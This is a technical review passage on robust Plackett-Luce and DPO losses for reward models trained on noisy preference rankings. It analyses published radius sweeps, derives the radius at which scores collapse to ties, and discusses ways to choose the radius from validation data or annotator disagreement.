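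Wu and colleagues tuned the two baselines, TV-DR-DPO and KLDPO, only on Qwen3-0.6B with 40% near-tie corruption. They then used those settings for every model and type of error, which may leave the baselines badly tuned elsewhere. The best scores from tuning, 0.270 and 0.267, are identical to the scores in the main results, so tuning and the final evaluation seem to have used the same prompts. That would slightly favour the baselines in the condition they were tuned on.

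More runs would have been feasible. One offline run took about an hour on eight consumer graphics cards, so comparing the nominal loss with the robust loss at a radius of 0.05, with five seeds in each of the five conditions, would take about 50 hours per model.

GPT-4 provided the clean rankings and the errors follow two simple rules, so better statistics wouldn't settle whether the loss helps with human rankings. The models also learned implicit DPO scores, and an explicit reward model may overfit wrong rankings to a different degree and need a different radius.

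### Newer work on noise and rankings

No independent replication or published reply seems to have appeared by late 2026. Newer methods for noisy preferences mostly work on pairs. *PORT* (2026) groups them into label smoothing, data filtering and reweighting, and the methods it names are variants of DPO. *PLC-DPO* (2026) tests label correction on UltraFeedback by reversing up to 30% of the pairs, with the same reversals for every method. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes penalised weights for preference data.

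*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) is more relevant to explicit reward models. It models how labels get corrupted and inverts that process, much as rDPO does, to derive a loss for reward models and a matching loss for DPO. It reports consistent improvements over strong baselines.

Recent work on whole rankings mostly tries to extract more information from them. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) train language models on a person's top choice or top few choices. One of their two models is a Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes exponentially less likely the further it is from a central ranking. *MoPLEx* (2026) fits a mixture of several PL models to serve several objectives at once, an approach better suited to real disagreement than to careless mistakes.

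Haldar and colleagues' own ranking loss improves on the nominal PL loss by more than Wu and colleagues' correction usually does. One version raised Kendall's tau from 0.044 to 0.108 for a 1.5B model and from 0.371 to 0.399 for a 7B model. They call it the total-variation version because training is meant to increase the total-variation distance between the distributions of higher-ranked and lower-ranked responses. The loss contains no ball of possible labels.

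This loss might still resist some wrong rankings, because it passes each implicit score through a logistic curve that flattens at both ends. If a label wrongly ranks a response with a score of −4 first, the loss pushes that score up only 7% as strongly as it would at a score of 0. The robust PL loss would push it up at nearly full strength. Haldar and colleagues kept only rankings with clear gaps between neighbouring responses (2,279 out of 3,854), so their experiments can't show whether this difference matters for wrong labels.

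## How large should the robustness radius be?

In published sweeps, the robust Plackett-Luce loss worked best with a radius of about 0.05 or none at all. Larger radii weaken the ranking signal. For a list of four responses, a radius above 0.59 makes the loss lowest when all four scores are equal, even if the label is correct. Methods that reweight the dataset seem to tolerate radii of up to about 0.2, but an explicit reward model trained with a much larger radius can do worse than random guessing.

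### Sweeps over the label-level radius

Wu and colleagues trained their smallest models at nine radii, with the radius applied to each ranking label. The table gives Kendall's tau on unaltered test rankings.

| Radius | Near-tie 40%, Qwen3-0.6B | Clean, Qwen3-0.6B | Top-rank 40%, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.268 | 0.291 | 0.203 |
| 0.05 | 0.274 | 0.282 | 0.226 |
| 0.10 | 0.264 | 0.261 | 0.206 |
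| 0.15 | 0.256 | 0.269 | 0.219 |
| 0.20 | 0.247 | 0.268 | 0.184 |
| 0.30 | 0.226 | 0.210 | 0.139 |
| 0.50 | 0.103 | 0.126 | 0.092 |
| 0.70 | 0.033 | 0.043 | −0.036 |
| 1.00 | −0.053 | −0.054 | −0.034 |

With clean labels, every positive radius lowers tau. With near-tie corruption, only a radius of 0.05 beats the nominal loss, by 0.006. With top-rank corruption, the three smallest positive radii beat it, by up to 0.023. With about 300 test lists, any of these gains could be due to chance, so the sweeps don't identify a best radius. They do show an upper limit, since tau falls by 0.04 to 0.08 at a radius of 0.30 and by more than half in all three columns at 0.50.

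The offline sweeps also include no radius between 0 and 0.05. In the online experiment, 0.02 was the best radius for the 0.6B model, so a smaller radius might have done better offline too.

At a radius of 1, the loss ignores the recorded rankings, so the near-tie and clean runs, which differ only in those rankings, use the same training procedure. Their tau values are almost identical, and the models put the right response first in about 24% of lists, compared with 25% for random guessing.

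### When do equal scores become the best answer?

The formula for the loss explains this decline. The thresholds below are calculated from that formula; Wu and colleagues do not report them. They apply to a single, correctly labeled list and a model that can set each score freely.

For two responses, the best gap is log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which reaches zero at a radius of 0.5.

For a longer list, start from equal scores and lower the last-placed response slightly. The recorded ranking favours this move. With three responses, the one in last place has a 1/3 chance of winning the first stage and a 1/2 chance of winning the second. It should have lost both, so the nominal loss pushes its score down with a strength of 1/3 + 1/2, or 5/6. But once its score is the lowest, the worst-case ranking puts it first and pushes its score up with a strength of 1 − 1/3, or 2/3. Lowering the score reduces the robust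 loss only while

(1 − ρ) × 5/6 > ρ × 2/3

which means only while ρ is below 5/9, or about 0.56. With four responses, the two strengths are 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 = 13/12 and 3/4, and the threshold is 13/22, or about 0.59. For the nine-response lists that some InstructGPT labellers ranked, it would be 0.67.

The loss is convex in the scores, so equal scores are optimal once no small change to them reduces it. Lowering the last-ranked response's score keeps reducing the loss up to a larger radius than any other change. Raising the first-ranked response's score, for example, stops reducing it at a radius of 4/9 with three responses and 9/22 with four.

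The scores at the top of a list therefore merge before those at the bottom. The next table gives the best gaps for a pair and for the list A, B, C.

| Radius | Pair | A ahead of B | B ahead of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 2.30 | 2.99 |
| 0.10 | 2.20 | 1.59 | 2.29 |
| 0.20 | 1.39 | 0.85 | 1.55 |
| 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 1.07 |
| 0.40 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Setting the slopes of the three-response loss to zero gives these values. If a is the exponential of A's lead over B, the solution satisfies

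ρ = (1 + a) / (1 + 2a + 2a²)

and B's lead over C is larger than A's lead over B by log 2. A and B tie when a = 1, which gives a radius of 2/5. Above that radius they stay tied, and only C remains separate until 5/9. For four responses, the same method gives a tie between the top two at about 0.35, between the top three at about 0.46 and between all four at 0.59.

A radius that is too large removes the difference between the top two responses before any other, which matters most to a developer who uses the reward model to pick the best answer. A radius tuned on pairs may also be too large for longer lists, since the top two responses tie at a radius of 0.5 in a pair but 0.35 in a list of four.

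The sweeps agree with the upper thresholds. At radii of 0.70 and 1, where the formula predicts equal scores, every tau is within two standard errors of zero. DPO training usually starts with every score at zero, so at these radii the model starts at the idealised solution, and moving away from it would not reduce the loss.

At a radius of 0.50, the formula predicts that only the last response is separated from the others. A model that kept its nominal accuracy on the three pairs containing that response, and guessed on the other three, would have half its nominal tau. For the three columns of the sweep, that would be 0.13, 0.15 and 0.10, compared with observed values of 0.10, 0.13 and 0.09. The match may be partly luck, because pairs containing the worst response are probably easier than average.

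Disagreement between labels probably explains why tau has already fallen at a radius of 0.30, where, according to the formula for one list, all four scores should still be in the right order. The robust loss turns narrow majorities into ties, and it erases more majority preferences as the radius grows. To keep any gap between scores, a majority has to exceed 53% at a radius of 0.05, 56% at 0.10, 63% at 0.20 and 71% at 0.30.

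### Large radii over the dataset

Mandal and colleagues provide the main evidence on explicit reward models. Their radius applies to the weights of the comparisons in a minibatch, so its values can't be compared directly with those in the sweeps above. They trained on 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, without adding label noise, and tested on RewardBench.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with standard errors for the five-run column.

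| Radius | Gemma 2B, five runs | Gemma 2B, a single run | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.3 ± 0.4 | 71.7 | 79.3 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 ± 0.1 | 72.7 | 77.6 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 ± 0.5 | 73.3 | 78.8 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 ± 4.0 | 74.6 | 69.1 |
| 0.6 | 56.2 ± 4.6 | 71.8 | 66.8 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 ± 5.3 | 73.3 | 63.2 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 ± 8.7 | 73.4 | 66.4 |

A radius of 0.2 gave the largest average gain over five runs, but that gain, 0.6 points, is smaller than its standard error. At this radius, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.4% on reasoning but fell from 45.0% to 42.5% on difficult chat questions, and the fall is statistically clearer than the rise. The Mistral model never scored above its baseline.

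At radii of 0.4 and above, the five-run average drops sharply, but the single run does not get worse. The standard error at a radius of 1 implies a standard deviation of about 19 points between runs, so some runs must have failed badly and others hardly at all. Mandal and colleagues don't say whether the single run is one of the five. If it is, the other four averaged about 58% at a radius of 0.4 and 40% at a radius of 1, and one successful run among four failures would account for most of the reported standard errors.

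The largest advertised gain also comes from the single run. Accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics subset rose 23.4 points, from 47.7% to 71.1%, at a radius of 0.4. A developer who trusted that result would choose a radius at which the average run lost 11 points overall. The mathematics score is unstable even without robustness. The ordinary Gemma reward models scored between 47.7% and 57.0%, depending on the run and which part of the training data the researchers left out.

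Mandal and colleagues also tried a chi-squared ball, on data without the HH-RLHF comparisons. Average accuracy rose from 73.0% with ordinary training to 74.5% at a radius of 0.2, then fell to 67.5% at 0.3 and 56.5% at 0.4. Under their definition, training with a chi-squared radius of ρ can move at most √(ρ/2) of the total weight, which is 0.32 for a radius of 0.2 and 0.39 for a radius of 0.3. Both kinds of ball therefore seem to put accuracy at risk when training can move roughly 40% of the weight.

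Some of these reward models did much worse than the 50% accuracy expected from a model that gives every answer the same score. With a chi-squared radius of 0.4, accuracy on the six programming subsets was 18% to 26%, compared with 82% to 88% for ordinary training, so the model had learned to score the wrong code higher. In the label-level sweep, by contrast, the ranking signal disappeared but didn't clearly reverse.

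The weighting may explain this. Each device processed 16 comparisons at a time. Under the TV method, the comparison with the highest loss gets 26% of the weight at a radius of 0.2, 46% at 0.4 and all of it at 1. An ordinary Gemma reward model ordered about 76% of familiar test pairs correctly. If its accuracy on training batches is similar, about 99% of batches contain at least one label that contradicts the model, and in those batches the highest loss always belongs to such a label. At a radius of 1, almost every update then trains the model towards a label that contradicts what it has learned, whether or not the label is right.

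If wrong labels cause the collapse, removing a noisy source of data should delay it to a larger radius. Mandal and colleagues left out HH-RLHF in one set of runs and Chatbot Arena conversations in another. Without HH-RLHF, accuracy stayed between 71.8% and 74.0% up to a TV radius of 0.8 and fell to 66.7% at 1. Without Chatbot Arena, it fell to 69.2% at 0.4 and 51.8% at 0.6. These results fit the idea that HH-RLHF labels cause the collapse, but the single run on the full data, which includes HH-RLHF, never collapsed. Results vary so much between runs that these single results can't show the cause.

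### Why did robust DPO keep improving?

Large radii helped when Mandal and colleagues applied the same reweighting to DPO. They used the same 400,000 comparisons and tested the policies on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs and on HHH-Alignment, a smaller dataset from a different source. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the policies ordered correctly.

| Radius | Gemma, Unified-Feedback | Gemma, HHH | Mistral, Unified-Feedback | Mistral, HHH |
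|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 69.5 | 75.5 |
| 0.1 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 69.7 | 77.3 |
| 0.2 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | 78.7 |
| 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 71.5 | 80.6 |
| 0.6 | 63.8 | 69.3 | 72.2 | 80.1 |
| 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 72.1 | 79.6 |
| 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 69.6 | 70.8 |

Gemma's accuracy on familiar data keeps rising up to a radius of 1, and the gain of 3.6 points is many times its standard error. On HHH-Alignment, however, both models' scores drop sharply at a radius of 1. The radius hardly mattered in a separate test on RewardBench, after training on only 20,000 comparisons. Robust DPO scored between 49% and 52% at every radius up to 0.8, and ordinary DPO scored 50.3%.

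Wu and colleagues reimplemented this method and KLDPO, trained Qwen3-0.6B on UltraFeedback, and got the opposite result. The rows below give tau for each setting, from mild to strong reweighting (high to low temperature for KLDPO).

| TV radius | Near-tie 40% | Clean | KLDPO temperature | Near-tie 40% | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.261 | 0.281 | 1.00 | 0.267 | 0.277 |
| 0.10 | 0.270 | 0.282 | 0.50 | 0.262 | 0.276 |
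| 0.20 | 0.251 | 0.259 | 0.20 | 0.242 | 0.231 |
| 0.40 | 0.209 | 0.232 | 0.10 | 0.233 | 0.212 |
| 0.80 | 0.119 | 0.189 | 0.05 | 0.206 | 0.241 |

Ordinary DPO scored 0.266 with near-tie corruption and 0.298 with clean labels. Above a radius of 0.10, the TV method lost accuracy in both conditions, so label corruption can't fully explain the loss. KLDPO did best at the highest temperature in the sweep. Since it approaches ordinary DPO as the temperature rises, an even higher temperature might have scored as well or better. Low temperatures did poorly, although Xu, Vemuri and colleagues favoured them when they introduced KLDPO.

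Undertraining may explain part of the contrast. Gemma trained with ordinary DPO ordered 60.9% of familiar pairs correctly, while the reward model built on the same base reached 76.5%. DPO scores start at zero, and Mandal and colleagues trained the policies for one pass over the data instead of two. If the score gaps were still within 0.1 of zero, all losses would lie between 0.64 and 0.74, and every label would have nearly equal influence on the update. The comparison with the highest loss would then be barely more likely than the rest to have a bad label. Concentrating the update on a few comparisons would also reduce averaging within each batch and might simply make the model learn faster. A reward model with large score gaps has far more extreme losses, and many of them may come from bad labels.

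If this account is right, ordinary DPO should catch up with more passes or a higher learning rate, but Mandal and colleagues don't report testing this. Batch size could also matter. They used eight comparisons per device for DPO and 16 for reward models, and the hardest of eight is usually less extreme than the hardest of 16. The two research teams also used different base models, datasets and measures, so the disagreement may have several causes.

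Mandal and colleagues' PPO experiments provide little guidance on choosing the radius. For Gemma, accuracy on familiar pairs stayed between 59.6% and 60.3% at every radius, even though the reward model's radius changed along with the policy's. Training used only 5,000 examples, so the policies may not have changed enough for the reward model's quality to matter.

### Why the best radius isn't the error rate

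In the near-tie sweep, 40% of the training rankings were wrong. A ball that covers errors at that rate needs a radius of 0.4, but the best radius in the sweep was 0.05, and radii near 0.4 seriously hurt performance.

One reason is that the ball treats every error as a complete reversal. For the list with scores 2, 1 and 0, reversing the whole ranking raises the loss by 3.0, whereas swapping two neighbours raises it by 0.8 or 1.0. If 40% of rankings contain one such swap, the expected loss rises by 0.32 to 0.40, the same amount that a radius of only 0.11 to 0.13 adds. A false winner that moves C to first place raises the loss by 2.0, so the matching radius at a 40% error rate is 0.27.

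Even these smaller values are well above 0.05, because matching the expected loss isn't the same as learning the right order. With unlimited data and freely chosen scores, no positive radius improves the order of pairs. A positive radius can help only by stopping the network from fitting individual ranking mistakes, so the best radius depends on how easily the network fits them.

Two datasets with the same share of wrong labels could need different radii. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) relates the harm from noisy labels to the number of samples, how tightly the data cluster and how well preferred responses separate from rejected ones. Standard training may work despite noisy labels when the data are tightly clustered and well separated, but the paper recommends a noise-aware method such as Dr. DPO when they aren't. It suggests checking this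 before training by measuring the difference between the embeddings of preferred and rejected responses. The theory covers preference optimisation in general and doesn't give a radius for a ranking label.

### Ways to choose the radius

**A clean validation set** is the most direct way to choose the radius. The developer trains reward models with several radii, including zero, and keeps the radius whose model best reproduces a set of trusted rankings. Based on the sweeps, 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 would be sensible candidates for the label-level loss. The validation metric should match how the reward model will be used. Accuracy on the top response matters if the model will pick the best answer. A developer who plans to run reinforcement learning also has to retune β for each radius.

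The validation set has to be large. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in tau take thousands of lists to detect, and with 300 lists the choice between a radius of 0 and one of 0.15 would be close to random. Repeated runs matter too, as Mandal and colleagues' single run shows. Wu and colleagues swept the radius and reported results at each value, but they didn't test the full procedure, which would mean choosing the radius on one set of prompts and measuring the benefit on another.

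Noisy rankings can replace trusted ones for validation if their errors are random. Suppose 20% of validation pairs have flipped labels. A model that orders a share x of the pairs correctly will agree with a share 0.2 + 0.6x of the labels, so the better model still scores higher on average. Differences between models shrink to 60% of their true size, and detecting them takes about 2.8 times as many pairs. But if the errors share a pattern, for example because annotators prefer long answers, validation on noisy rankings will favour whichever radius lets the model learn that pattern best.

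Annotator disagreement gives a rough starting point for the radius, once the developer subtracts the disagreement that the Plackett-Luce model already predicts. HH-RLHF's 63% agreement would imply a 25% error rate per person if every pair had a clear answer, but the sweeps suggest that a radius of 0.25 is harmful. Clear cases are more informative. At a score gap of 4, the model predicts that 1.8% of labels will favor the lower-scored response. If 5% do, the excess corresponds to a flip rate of about 3.3%, which suggests a radius of 0.03 or less. The scores for this check should come from trusted labels, because flipped labels shrink the fitted gaps and would hide part of the excess.

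Nobody seems to have tested this calculation to set the robust PL radius. The closest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, whose DPO-PRO method starts from an estimate q of the share of annotators who prefer one response. Their chi-squared ball lets the preference probability move by up to √(ρ × q × (1 − q)), in effect giving each pair its own TV radius.

| Share preferring A | TV radius at DPO-PRO's ρ = 0.008 | TV radius at DPO-PRO's ρ = 0.1 |
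|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.045 | 0.158 |
| 80% | 0.036 | 0.126 |
| 95% | 0.019 | 0.069 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The smaller setting did better in their UltraFeedback experiment without added flips. It moves a probability by at most 0.045, close to the 0.05 that worked best for Wu and colleagues. However, the two losses treat disagreement differently, and the benefit over ordinary DPO depended on the judge.

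A radius that varies by example would suit data from annotators of unequal reliability. Suppose one worker reports their real ranking 97% of the time and another 70% of the time, and the developer sets the radii to 0.03 and 0.30. On a list of three, training on the first worker's label would widen the gap between the top two scores until it reached 2.81. With the second worker's label, the gap would stop growing at 0.38. The best radius is usually below the error rate, so the developer would probably want to scale both radii down, but their ratio would still reflect what is known about the workers.

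The radius in the label-level loss can vary between lists without new mathematics, because the worst case for each list depends only on that list. *TPO* (2026), which is designed to make DPO work on unfamiliar data, already uses a loss of this kind for pairs. It adds ρ × max(score gap, 0) to the loss, as the robust PL loss does for two responses, but with a separate radius ρ for each group. Because TPO addresses changes in the data rather than wrong rankings, it doesn't show how to set the radii from annotator errors. Wu and colleagues say that the radius must be tuned and leave adaptive choices to future work.
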